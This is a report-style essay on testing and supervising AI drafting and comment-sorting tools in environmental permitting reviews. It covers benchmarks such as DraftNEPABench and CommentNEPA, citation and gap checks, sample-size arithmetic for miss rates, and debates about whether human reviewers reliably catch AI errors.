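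The department then corrected the document but left in a reference to a non-existent study. The reference's new link led to a real study of mental health, which could not support the resolution's claim about academic achievement. Bishop said the board reviewed and voted on this version. Linking to a real study had made the error harder to see, because a reader now had to open the study and understand it.

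A tool can also quote a genuine source correctly when the source doesn't apply to the case at hand. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, describes a fixed-sequence tool that drafted a safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The search had returned general NRC guidance written for other types of reactor.

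An agency therefore has to ask several questions about each citation, and software can answer only some of them:

| Question | Who can answer it | An error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does a source with this title exist at this address? | Software | Alaska's link to the Facebook paper |
| Does the quoted passage occur in the source? | Software | An invented quotation from the rancher |
| Does the passage support the sentence? | A specialist, with software flagging doubtful cases | Alaska's corrected reference to the mental health study |
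| Does the source apply to this project? | A specialist | The wrong fuel in the Idaho report |

Mandelli and colleagues' tool helps a specialist check whether the retrieved passages support each sentence. It measures how similar the sentence is to those passages and flags any that score below 0.30. This is a reasonable way to direct attention, but the score reflects similarity of meaning, and sentences that contradict each other can still be very similar. For example, the tool would probably flag neither "Tortoises occupy the northern washes" nor "Tortoises do not occupy the northern washes" when comparing them with the same survey.

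### Showing gaps and conflicts

The tool also has to report missing evidence. Before any writing starts, Mandelli and colleagues' software compares the retrieved passages with a list of topics that each section must cover, and warns the analyst about topics with no evidence. While drafting, the model has to insert a visible marker wherever it lacks information. The first draft contained 201 of these markers, in 28 of the 47 sections the model wrote.

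In a draft going to a specialist, a placeholder that names a missing report is much more useful than a smooth sentence that hides the gap. Sinha Roy and colleagues, however, counted it as a loss of quality when their tool wrote that some dimensions were still "to be confirmed" from a named engineering report. In a finished document, it would be.

Markers can also wrongly report information as missing. The search component in Sinha Roy and colleagues' tool could not read tables or images, so a number printed in a table did not reach the model. A marker should therefore state what the tool searched. If it reads "No tortoise survey found in these 14 documents, two of them unreadable", the biologist knows to check the two scans. If it reads only "no survey available", she might stop looking.

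Conflicting values need the same treatment. Mandelli and colleagues' software checked the finished draft for quantities whose values differed between sections, and found three. One was the reactor's rated power, which differed between two chapters because one source gave a limit that a later amendment had changed. For this reason, the tool keeps a register of current and superseded documents, and uses an old version only when the current ones lack the evidence. In the solar farm's file, the same register would keep a 2019 tortoise survey from being used unnoticed in place of a newer one.

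The conflict check compares numbers as text and does not convert units, so it would flag 500 pounds per square inch and the equivalent 3.45 megapascals as a disagreement. A specialist can dismiss that false alarm in a minute. A tool that chose between conflicting values itself would save that minute but could leave the wrong limit in the report. The software should show both values with their sources and leave the choice to someone who knows why they differ.

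### Specialists as designers

The tool can mark a gap only for a topic that someone has listed. No standard list for a solar farm includes one rancher's well, and only people who have done such reviews know which other subjects tend to be left out. Specialists therefore need to help write the instructions, long before they have a draft to correct.

Sinha Roy and colleagues asked safety analysts which source documents to use but, by their own account, did not use the analysts' input to develop the prompts. When the analysts reviewed the output, they complained that sections meant as overviews went into detail about particular systems, while important numbers were missing. In the research reactor project, the developers fixed all nine faulty sections by changing instructions and settings, without changing the underlying code. One fix was to set the search to look for low-enriched fuel, which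 required someone who knew what fuel the reactor used.

Settings that look purely technical also affect what the draft says. Sinha Roy and colleagues varied how closely a passage had to match the query before the tool would use it. With a loose threshold, the draft filled up with plausible remarks about nuclear plants in general, and with the strictest it lost details such as the wind and snow loads on the building. They judged this by reading samples of one section, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a solar farm. But a biologist should see how each setting changes the tortoise chapter before a programmer chooses one.

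The NRC is building its tools with reviewers from the start. Its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, launched in August 2025 and answers from the commission's own documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Staff can use versions called Companions, each combining standing rules, selected documents and tested prompts for a particular job. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes a Technical Reviewer Companion for reviewing requests to raise a reactor's power output. These reviews cover about 120 technical areas. The Companion compares an application with earlier ones, checks it against questions the NRC has asked before, and extracts the relevant terms of the plant's licence. Reactor and containment specialists are testing its prompts on current applications.

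One lesson Nakanishi lists is that "AI performs best when input is curated", meaning that people have selected and prepared the documents. The NRC has published no measurements to support this, but the Idaho errors suggest the same, since general guidance for other reactors led one tool to get the fuel wrong. The NRC has kept to this approach, and its plans for 2026 included both more curated data sets and trials of AI agents (Flanders and Sall, 2025, *NRC's AI Journey*). It has since reportedly put its data, AI and software development teams under one official and placed technical staff in the offices that do the reviews (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*).

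Curation has a drawback, because whoever selects the documents decides what the tool can find. Past practice is not a neutral standard either, and the NRC's reviewers are using the project to ask which of their traditional questions to applicants are still necessary. An agency should let specialists see the full list of documents behind a tool, including which ones were removed and why, and let them add to it.

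### No final text without a named reviewer

Bishop said the Alaskan document was a first draft, posted on the state's website by mistake. A spokesperson had earlier called the false references "placeholders". Nothing in the process stopped a draft with unchecked references from reaching the public.

The tool should block the export of a section as final if it still contains a gap marker or an unresolved conflict, or until a named specialist who is competent in the subject has accepted it. If anyone changes an accepted section, or the tool regenerates it, the acceptance should lapse.

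The lock also has to cover copies. Mandelli and colleagues' tool produces two versions of each draft, one with full citations and a cleaner one without them. People will prefer to read and forward the clean version, but a hydrologist can't use it to check where "minor and temporary" came from. Reviewers should work in the cited version, and the software should create the clean copy only after they have accepted the text.

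## Testing the tool before and during use

A hydrologist who signs a groundwater section needs to know which errors the tool makes and how often. Developers usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring several systems. PNNL researchers have published results for drafting impact statements and sorting public comments. An agency still has to run its own tests, because its files, its software and the current model differ from the ones PNNL used.

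### DraftNEPABench

*DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 102 drafting tasks. Each task was to draft all or part of a section from one of 22 published environmental impact statements. Nineteen specialists who had drafted such statements prepared the tasks. For each task, a specialist wrote instructions, listed the source documents and wrote a rubric, which is a set of criteria scored from 1 (missing or seriously flawed) through 3 (partially correct) to 5 (fully correct and complete). For example, the rubric for a section on land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory covered the acreage, the night lights visible to the public and the correct use of the Bureau of Land Management's ratings for visual contrast.

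The researchers compared three coding agents with three simpler retrieval systems. Coding agents are built for programming but can also draft documents. The retrieval systems used the same language models as the agents. Each system wrote five drafts per task. Three language models then acted as judges and scored every draft five times. The average scores were:

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall |
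|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (agent) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Codex CLI (agent) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI (agent) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 |

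The agents' drafts were noticeably more accurate and better organised than the retrieval systems' drafts, but hardly any clearer. GPT-5 with retrieval scored 4.11 for clarity but 1.90 for accuracy, where a 2 means the draft is incomplete or has several factual errors. Gemini CLI scored higher for accuracy and lower for clarity, so someone choosing between the two by clarity would have picked the less accurate draft. Even the best agent scored a full point higher for clarity than for accuracy.

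Clear writing by a person is at least some evidence that they understand the subject. A contractor who doesn't understand an aquifer will often write a muddled section about it, and the reviewer can see that something is wrong. A language model can write fluently even when it is wrong, so an agency should set a separate minimum score for accuracy. If it only averages the four criteria, a draft that scores 5 for clarity, 5 for structure, 4 for references and 2 for accuracy gets a 4, which the scale describes as "mostly correct".

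Staff also can't predict from their own experience which sections the tool will get wrong. The specialists had rated each task by the effort it would take a person, and the agents did no worse on the harder tasks. One judge gave Claude Code 3.82 on the easiest group and 4.27 on the hardest. But the specialists who read the drafts found simple descriptions, such as those of air quality, more reliably usable than sections that needed analysis or data from several places. An agency should test each type of section separately and have specialists read the results.

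### Specialists and AI systems as graders

The three agents produced 1,530 drafts, far more than the specialists could read. Acharya and colleagues therefore chose 25 tasks and used the AI judges' scores to pick the best of each agent's five drafts for each task. They removed the agents' names, and the specialist who had written each task scored the drafts. Claude Code's average rose to 4.10, with 4.12 for accuracy and 4.09 for clarity, so the gap between accuracy and clarity had almost disappeared.

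Some of the improvement probably comes from the selection. The judges could compare each draft with the published section, which does not exist yet when an agency is writing about a new solar farm. The agency could generate five drafts and use an AI judge to choose one, but the judge would have much less information. A hydrologist who opens the tool's first draft should expect it to be worse than the drafts the specialists saw.

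However, the AI judges may also have been too harsh. Some of the published sections contained outdated regulatory information, and the judges marked agents down for using newer material found online. The researchers had told the specialists to accept such updates. The true accuracy of an ordinary Claude Code draft may therefore lie between 3.47 and 4.12.

Specialists and AI judges agreed that Claude Code was best but disagreed about second place. On the 25 tasks, the judges gave Codex CLI an average of about 3.25 and Gemini CLI about 2.88, while the specialists gave Codex CLI 3.19 and Gemini CLI 3.43. A judge's score typically differed from a specialist's by 0.5 to 0.86 points, which can be enough to turn "partially correct" into "mostly correct". AI judges are therefore a poor basis for accepting any one draft, though they are useful for comparing hundreds of drafts after a change of settings.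 Scores also depend on which specialist does the grading. Specialists who had not written the tasks tended to be stricter about accuracy when they scored some of the drafts.

An automatic score can also miss a serious error. Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, tested four versions of a system that matched incidents at two Dutch coke plants with the conditions in their permits. One version cited conditions from the wrong plant in 58.1% of its reports, and another never did. Yet the four versions' scores on a widely used measure of factual support ranged only from 0.79 to 0.83. The measure compared each report with the evidence supplied and the passages the search returned, so a report that accurately described the wrong plant's conditions could still score well.

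The researchers found the problem by labelling each condition with the plant it applied to and checking the citations against those labels. BLM could do the same for conditions copied from other solar farms. A report that passes this check may still cite the wrong condition for the right site, so a specialist also has to read it.

### What newer models change

The models tested in DraftNEPABench date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. PNNL has built a larger suite, NEPABench, with more than 10,000 test items for drafting, comment processing and other permitting tasks. PNNL also offers MAPLE, software that runs models through permitting benchmarks. An agency can use these to compare models before preparing a more expensive test of its own.

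Results for newer models in other fields show why an average score is not enough. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) tested patent drafting, with 80 out of 100 as the experts' threshold for a usable draft. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 83 and 85 with four kinds of agent software, but the share of its cases that passed ranged from 53% to 77%. The software with the highest average, 85, had the lowest pass rate, 53%. This may be partly because cases without a score counted as failures but did not lower the average. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 85, so an agency should ask what share of drafts was usable, and with which software.

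Documents that mix text with tables and images are still difficult for AI models. A leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page covers tasks built from professionals' own PDF files, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 35%. The tasks don't involve permitting, but a solar farm's file also consists largely of PDFs, many with maps and survey tables.

### CommentNEPA against past human work

The main evidence on comment sorting comes from Raab and colleagues, who ran CommentNEPA on 1,616 letters from four past reviews. They compared its output, produced without specialists' feedback, with the passages specialists had already selected and categorized.

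They used two measures. Recall is the share of the specialists' selections that the tool also made, and precision is the share of the tool's selections that the specialists had also made. For quoted sentences, recall was 23.1% and precision 73.7%. For categories, recall was 49.9% and precision 38.1%. The percentages are easier to picture as counts for every 1,000 selections by specialists:

| | Chosen by specialists | Chosen by the tool | Chosen by both | Missed by the tool | Chosen by the tool alone |
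|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 | 313 | 231 | 769 | 82 |
| Category labels | 1,000 | 1,310 | 499 | 501 | 811 |

The labels were much less precise than the quotations. More than half of the labels the tool added did not match a specialist's.

Recall for sentences varied between reviews. It was 47.0% on 49 letters about a nuclear fuel plant, 17.9% on 287 letters about permits for harming migratory birds, and 23.5% on 1,198 letters about BLM's Western Solar Plan. The last of these most closely resembles the solar-farm review. Recall also fell as letters got longer, which could be a serious weakness because a long letter may contain the most detailed technical evidence.

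But the specialists selected passages that could stand alone as comments, sometimes most of a letter, while CommentNEPA quotes only the sentences that best support each concern. For example, one letter about the Western Solar Plan argued for a particular alternative. A specialist marked the whole excerpt and categorized it as "Preferred Alternative". The tool chose the same category but quoted only four sentences, so it scored poorly on sentence recall although it had identified the main point. The category scores have a similar problem, because specialists gave each passage one category and the tool could use the same sentence under several.

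Raab and colleagues offer four possible reasons why recall fell in longer letters:

- Language models may overlook material in long texts.
- They may tend to choose only a few quotations, however long the letter is.
- The task asked for the most relevant quotations, whereas specialists might select every relevant sentence.
- Some specialists select long continuous passages, which lowers the tool's measured recall.

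The first two would be faults in the tool, while the others come from the comparison. The results don't show how much each contributes, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether the tool loses critical information.

A better test would count points instead of sentences. Before running the tool, a specialist lists every point in a letter that the agency would need to consider. After running it, she checks whether each point appears in the output under a category that the right person will read. For example, the falling water level in the rancher's well counts as found if it reaches the hydrologist, even if the tool quotes only one sentence about it. If the tool quotes three sentences from the rancher's letter and all of them are about lorries, it has missed the problem with the well.

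PNNL now offers a version of CommentNEPA that detects duplicate submissions and lets users move comments between categories. Moving a comment corrects a wrong label but does not recover a point the tool never extracted.

### Claims about time saved

OpenAI (2026), which worked with PNNL on DraftNEPABench, announced that the 19 specialists saw potential to save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. The benchmark paper gives average agent run times of about 8 to 14 minutes per task but no times for people drafting or checking the same sections, so the 15% seems to be the specialists' estimate. Neither source explains whether that estimate includes the time needed to check a draft.

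The estimate also applies only to drafting. If five hours is 15% of the work, writing the subsection by hand takes about 33 hours, and the agency must still complete field surveys, consultations and comment periods. A saving of this size could not by itself cut approval times "from months to weeks", which OpenAI expects to happen over time. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) makes a firmer claim in its title than in its text, which refers to the benchmark's "potential for speeding up workflows". The specialists found some Codex CLI drafts directly usable, but said others needed more work than writing the section without AI.

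PNNL has also advertised efficiency gains of up to 50% for federal specialists. Its slides list feedback from beta testing that includes a gain of about 50% in researching past reviews and an average time saving of 94% in processing comments before the agency replies to them. The slides don't describe how these savings were measured or whether testers checked the output.

According to the same slides, CommentNEPA processes more than 2,500 comments an hour, or one in less than one and a half seconds. That rate can only cover the software's processing time. If staff spent two minutes checking each comment, 2,500 comments would take them about 83 hours. How much time the agency saves depends mostly on how many comments people still read.

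To find the net saving, an agency has to count all the staff time that the tool requires. Suppose a groundwater section takes a specialist 30 hours to write by hand. The figures below are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

| Work on the section | Hours with AI |
|---|---|
| Prepare the documents and instructions | 2 |
| Check each statement against its source | 14 |
| Correct and rewrite | 8 |
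| Total | 24 |

The tool saves 6 hours, or 20%. A manager who left out the checking would report a saving of 20 hours.

Now suppose that one draft in five is unusable, and the specialist discovers this only after checking it. She has spent 2 hours on preparation and 4 on checking, and still needs 30 to write the section, a total of 36 hours. The average across all sections is then 26.4 hours, and the saving drops to 3.6 hours, or 12%. If using the tool also adds a 2% chance of a mistake that later takes 200 hours to fix, the expected extra work is 4 hours per section, slightly more than the saving.

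A timed trial can replace these invented numbers with real ones, but it needs careful design. *Ishigaki-IDS* (2026) reports a small trial of a model that drafts technical requirements for digital building plans. Six people each did two tasks, and the researchers caution that part of the time saved may come from the order of the tasks or growing familiarity with them. An agency can reduce this problem by having half its specialists start with the tool and half without it, on sections of similar difficulty. It should time each section until the specialist accepts the text as final.

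### Cases from the agency's own files

A general benchmark can show which models are worth trying. Benchmarks in environmental science mostly test knowledge and the ability to explain it, as *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) points out, while enforcement staff also have to apply facts within legal procedures. The agents in DraftNEPABench received clear instructions and a list of the right documents, but a real file might contain two versions of a tortoise survey, an unreadable scan and a misfiled letter.

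The agency should build its test from completed reviews and keep some of their disorder. It should deliberately include unusual cases, such as a site where one late letter changed the groundwater analysis. It should also include some reviews it never published, because a model may have been trained on the published ones, and an agent with web access could find the finished section online and copy it.

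Specialists should write down the correct answers before they see any output, because a fluent draft can persuade a reader that a missing fact was unimportant. But they shouldn't assume the old file was right. OpenAI reports that some apparent errors in DraftNEPABench came from outdated references and weak criteria, which the team had to correct. In several cases, specialists also judged Claude Code's draft to be as good as the published text or better. Where the tool and the file disagree, a second specialist should decide which is correct without knowing which answer came from the tool.

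The scoring should give more weight to misses than to false alarms. Suppose two tools search the same set of letters for points about groundwater:

| | Misses | False alarms | Errors if all count equally | Score if a miss counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5 | 200 | 205 | 300 |
| Tool B | 20 | 50 | 70 | 450 |

A lower score is better, so tool B does better if all errors count equally and tool A does better with the weighting. The agency should choose the weight before it sees the results, using its own estimate of each error's consequences. Dismissing a false alarm might take five minutes, while a miss could leave a mistake in the final decision. Some misses, such as omitting the only survey that found tortoises, should disqualify the tool whatever its total score.

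### Removing evidence to see whether the tool notices

A tool can give a correct answer without using the evidence, by repeating what reviews of similar projects usually conclude. To check for this, staff can remove one piece of evidence, run the case again and compare the results.

Jurkevicius and Hsu did this with 74 incidents at the Dutch coke plants. For each incident, GPT-5.1 received air quality readings, weather data and a summary of any matching complaints from residents. It wrote a report on each incident and then recommended whether the whole month required a formal investigation. Given all the evidence, it answered "Inconclusive" in all three runs. Without the air quality readings, it answered "Yes" in two of three runs.

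The model gave a firmer recommendation when it had less evidence. That might still be sensible, because an investigation could obtain the missing measurements. With only three runs, chance may also have played a part. An inspector would have to read the model's stated reasons to find out whether it had treated the missing measurements as grounds for investigating or had ignored them.

Removing the complaints did not measurably change the scores or the recommendation. The researchers suggest this was because permits don't regulate complaints directly, so the model had no rule connecting complaints to a condition. An agency that promises to consider residents' reports would want to know this before using such a tool.

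For the solar farm, staff could try several changes:

- Delete the tortoise survey. The draft should mark the gap and give no estimate of tortoise numbers.
- Replace the survey with an older version. The tool should warn that a newer one exists, provided that its register of documents lists it.
- Add a second well record that contradicts the first. The draft should show both values.
- Delete the rancher's letter. If the groundwater summary stays the same, her letter was having no effect on it.

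Jurkevicius and Hsu replaced the missing data with a note that it was unavailable. A harder test is to remove the data without leaving a note, as would happen if someone forgot to upload a file. OpenAI warns that models may not flag incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources without explicit instructions. The agency should therefore run this test with the same instructions its staff will use.

Staff should first run the unchanged case several times to see how much the output varies by itself. In the Dutch test, repeated reports on the same incident had an average overlap of 0.84 in the conditions they cited, where 1 would mean identical lists. Removing evidence lowered the overlap only slightly, to 0.81 or 0.82, so anyone who looked at just the citations could have concluded that the evidence hardly mattered.

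### How many cases are enough

Suppose the tool finds the important survey in every one of 25 test cases. This is encouraging, but a tool that misses one survey in ten would also pass such a test about 7% of the time. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of finding no misses. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a bound of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. If the test finds one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

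| Number of cases | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 12% | about 19% |
| 100 | about 3% | about 4.7% |
| 300 | about 1% | about 1.6% |
| 500 | about 0.6% | about 0.9% |

An agency needs about 300 test cases without a miss to support a claim that the tool misses fewer than 1% of items. The 25 tasks that specialists graded in DraftNEPABench would have been too few to support that claim even if every draft had been perfect.

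Only cases that contain something to find count towards the total. Testing the tool on 300 files without a tortoise survey would not measure how often it misses one. The cases should also be independent and resemble the work the tool will do. Using 300 points from ten letters is a much weaker test than using one point from each of 300 letters, because a tool that handles one long letter badly may miss every point in it.

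The agency should set the number of test cases in advance. If developers correct the tool after each miss and rerun the same cases until no misses remain, they have shown only that it can pass those cases. They need new cases to estimate how often it will fail in future.

Finding 300 suitable letters is easy after a large comment period, but a single BLM office may not be able to find 300 reviews in which one tortoise survey was decisive. Several offices could pool their cases, or the agency could accept that it can't show that the tool's miss rate is low and keep the biologist's second search.

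### Parallel running and repeat tests

After testing the tool on old files, the agency should run it alongside the normal process for a while before relying on it for new reviews. The hydrologist reads the letters and writes down her findings without seeing the tool's output, and a colleague then compares the two. This doubles part of the work, so the agency might limit it to one comment period or a few sections. The agency can also use this period to record how long checking takes under normal deadlines.

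Once the tool is in regular use, the agency can look for misses by sampling what the tool set aside. Suppose the tool sorts 5,000 letters about the solar farm and labels 4,000 as containing nothing new. If a specialist reads 300 of those at random and finds no new point, the agency can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of the 4,000 contain one. But 1% of 4,000 is 40 letters, and the rancher's could be among them. For a technical subject with so much at stake, the agency may decide to read all 4,000.

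The agency should repeat its main tests whenever the supplier changes the model. In the Dutch study, moving from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5-nano lowered the share of legal statements supported by the retrieved conditions from 0.644 to 0.478, while moving to GPT-5-mini left the share almost unchanged. A newer model will often do better overall but worse on one task the agency depends on. Changes to the instructions, the search settings or the agent software can have similar effects, so they need at least a shorter test.

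A repeat test should combine the original cases with some new ones. The original cases allow a direct comparison between versions, and the new ones show whether developers have tuned the tool to the earlier test. The agency can't run these tests if it doesn't know the model has changed, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of each change and keep the old version available until the agency has finished testing the new one.

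## Arranging the review so that the specialist really judges

Even a well-tested tool will sometimes be wrong, and the agency then depends on a specialist to notice. Whether she does depends on both what she knows and how the agency arranges her work. Automation bias can lead a hydrologist who has read forty accurate summaries of comments to skim the forty-first, which leaves out the rancher's well. A related tendency, selective adherence, is to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. A biologist who expects few tortoises in a valley might accept a draft that reports none, yet check every source behind a draft that reports many.

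### What experiments have found

Researchers in the Netherlands looked for both tendencies by asking people to judge teachers. Each participant saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. A third experiment, with civil servants, found neither effect. The civil servants may have been wary because the Dutch government had recently faced a scandal over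 its use of an algorithm in childcare benefits.

These results suggest that people don't automatically trust software more than they trust an expert, and that a contractor's report could mislead a reviewer much as software could. But the participants had the contradictory evidence in front of them. A permit reviewer works through hundreds of statements, and the evidence against one of them may be in a file she hasn't opened.

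Other professionals have done much worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong answer. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment described in the paper, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Both experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so they offer little evidence about current models, but they are still relevant to how people review AI output. The recruiters' result becomes more worrying as the tools improve.

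People can also trust a tool too little and reject good advice. To see how these mistakes balance out, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. Both papers measure differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.5 is a medium-sized difference.

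| | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | October 2026 update, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 results) |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The pattern was the same with much more capable models.

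Two tasks from the 2024 analysis show what can go wrong. The same kind of AI system, 73% accurate on both tasks, helped people identify birds and spot fake hotel reviews:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Across the 106 experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (effect size +0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the people were worse (−0.54). A hydrologist is probably better than the AI at judging a conclusion about an aquifer. A general editor is more likely to be worse than the AI at this, in which case her approval might add nothing or even make the draft worse.

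Splitting a groundwater section into description and conclusions may help, because in the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these are associations and may reflect other features of the experiments. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

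For a permitting agency, the relevant comparison is usually with people working alone, because a specialist has to make the judgement anyway. That comparison favours using AI, although results can improve on average even when the biologist has accepted a false statement about tortoises.

### The case against relying on a reviewer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) strongly criticises human review as a safeguard. He examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight, including 23 laws and bills. Green argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most research suggests that they can't do so reliably. He also argues that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because an agency can answer doubts about a faulty tool by pointing to the person who reviews its output. The agency can then keep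 the tool, and the reviewer is likely to be blamed when it fails.

Green would keep human review, but he wants the agency to justify both the tool and the review in writing, with evidence that the review works, and to obtain public approval before using either. Without that evidence, the agency should not use the tool in the decision.

His examples are mostly tools that score people, such as those that advise judges on releasing defendants before trial. A judge cannot look up whether such a score is right. So the first step of the argument is weaker for statements that a specialist can check against a source than it is for conclusions, but the demand for evidence makes sense for both.

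In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling objects that the phrase "human in the loop" demotes people who should be directing the work to a checkpoint in someone else's process. She also argues that officials work out their reasons partly by writing them. Judges sometimes find that a ruling they had settled on "doesn't write", meaning that its problems appear only when they try to set down the reasons. A biologist who has to explain why one survey in a dry spring is enough may likewise discover that she can't, but she may never try if the AI's draft already contains a smooth explanation.

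Dooling concludes that officials who have a duty to give reasons should write those reasons themselves, and she does not think editing a draft is enough. She is writing about federal rules, and she objects to drafting by contractors and outside interests as well as by machines. In permitting, her objection would apply to much more than AI, since BLM already lets developers prepare studies. An agency could accept a narrower version that requires the specialist to write only the conclusions.

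Critics of the US rulemaking process argue that staff already become attached to a proposal long before the public comments on it. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida acknowledges this criticism but replies that AI could make the problem worse. An employee told to rebut every critical comment may develop doubts while writing, but a language model given the same instruction will probably just produce the rebuttals.

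The most practical reply to these objections is that agencies already know how to supervise fallible staff. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes treating a language model's work like a junior employee's, with closer review where a mistake would do more harm. He would limit the agency's output to what staff can check, and rule out AI wherever checking takes as much effort as doing the work. For instance, a lawyer can confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but confirming that it fits all relevant decisions means doing the research again.

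Ascher admits that staff with enough time may still approve drafts without much thought. His reply to the critics therefore holds only if the agency measures what its reviewers catch, which is close to what Green asked for.

### How many errors are left

The number that matters to the public is how many errors remain after the review:

errors left = tool's error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an agency replaces its drafting tool with a more accurate one, and its reviewers relax:

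| In 1,000 statements | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 8 |
| Errors left | 10 (1.0%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The new tool makes fewer than half as many errors, but slightly more errors remain in the published document. To do as well as before, reviewers would have to catch at least 50% of the new tool's errors. The percentages are invented, but the recruiters' behaviour shows why reviewers might plausibly catch a smaller share. A reviewer who finds an error in every twenty statements is regularly reminded to keep looking, but at one in fifty she may read for an hour without finding any.

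The formula leaves out the errors a reviewer can introduce by changing correct statements. If she spoils 1% of the new tool's 980 correct statements, she adds about 10 errors and raises the total from 12 to about 22. With the hotel reviews, the AI alone got 27 in 100 wrong and people using it got 31 wrong, so they spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected.

A single catch rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 10 of the new tool's 20 errors are wrong numbers, of which the reviewer catches 8, and the other 10 are omissions, of which she catches 1. Her overall catch rate is 45%, but 9 of the 11 errors she misses are omissions, and one of them could be the rancher's well. An agency should estimate the catch rate separately for each kind of error.

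### Twelve minutes for a draft

A proposal to cut federal regulations shows how small the human part in rulemaking can become. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained slides from the US DOGE Service, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that Elon Musk had led. The slides proposed using AI to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate roughly half (Natanson, 2025, *DOGE Builds AI Tool*). According to the slides, the tool would save an estimated 93% of the labour.

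Ascher and Lewis point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the slides allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read 3,000 words in 12 minutes, with no time to open any sources. At the slides' highest estimate of 500,000 comments, the total time for comments would be about 83 minutes, enough to read about 28 of them at three minutes each.

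The slides assumed that removing a section of regulation takes 36 staff hours without AI and 2.4 with the tool. Even the 36-hour figure was doubtful. Silver, in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, recalls that one rule he helped write at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau occupied seven lawyers and economists almost full-time for over a year. He agrees that a smaller team could repeal it. But part of that rule limits how lenders may pay loan officers, and repealing that part would automatically bring a much stricter statute into force. A reviewer with 12 minutes and a well-written draft could easily miss this, because the problem lies outside the draft.

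The officials involved described the plan differently. A White House spokesman told the Post that "no single plan has been approved", and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which tried the tool, said it was meant to add to staff's judgement. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), the slides left all decisions to policy and legal teams. The foundation welcomed the experiment but asked whether agencies would follow that instruction. In documents that FedScoop saw, HUD's programme staff were promised control at every step. DOGE's former general counsel has since written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work. Twelve minutes may also be enough for some deletions, such as a reference to an office that no longer exists.

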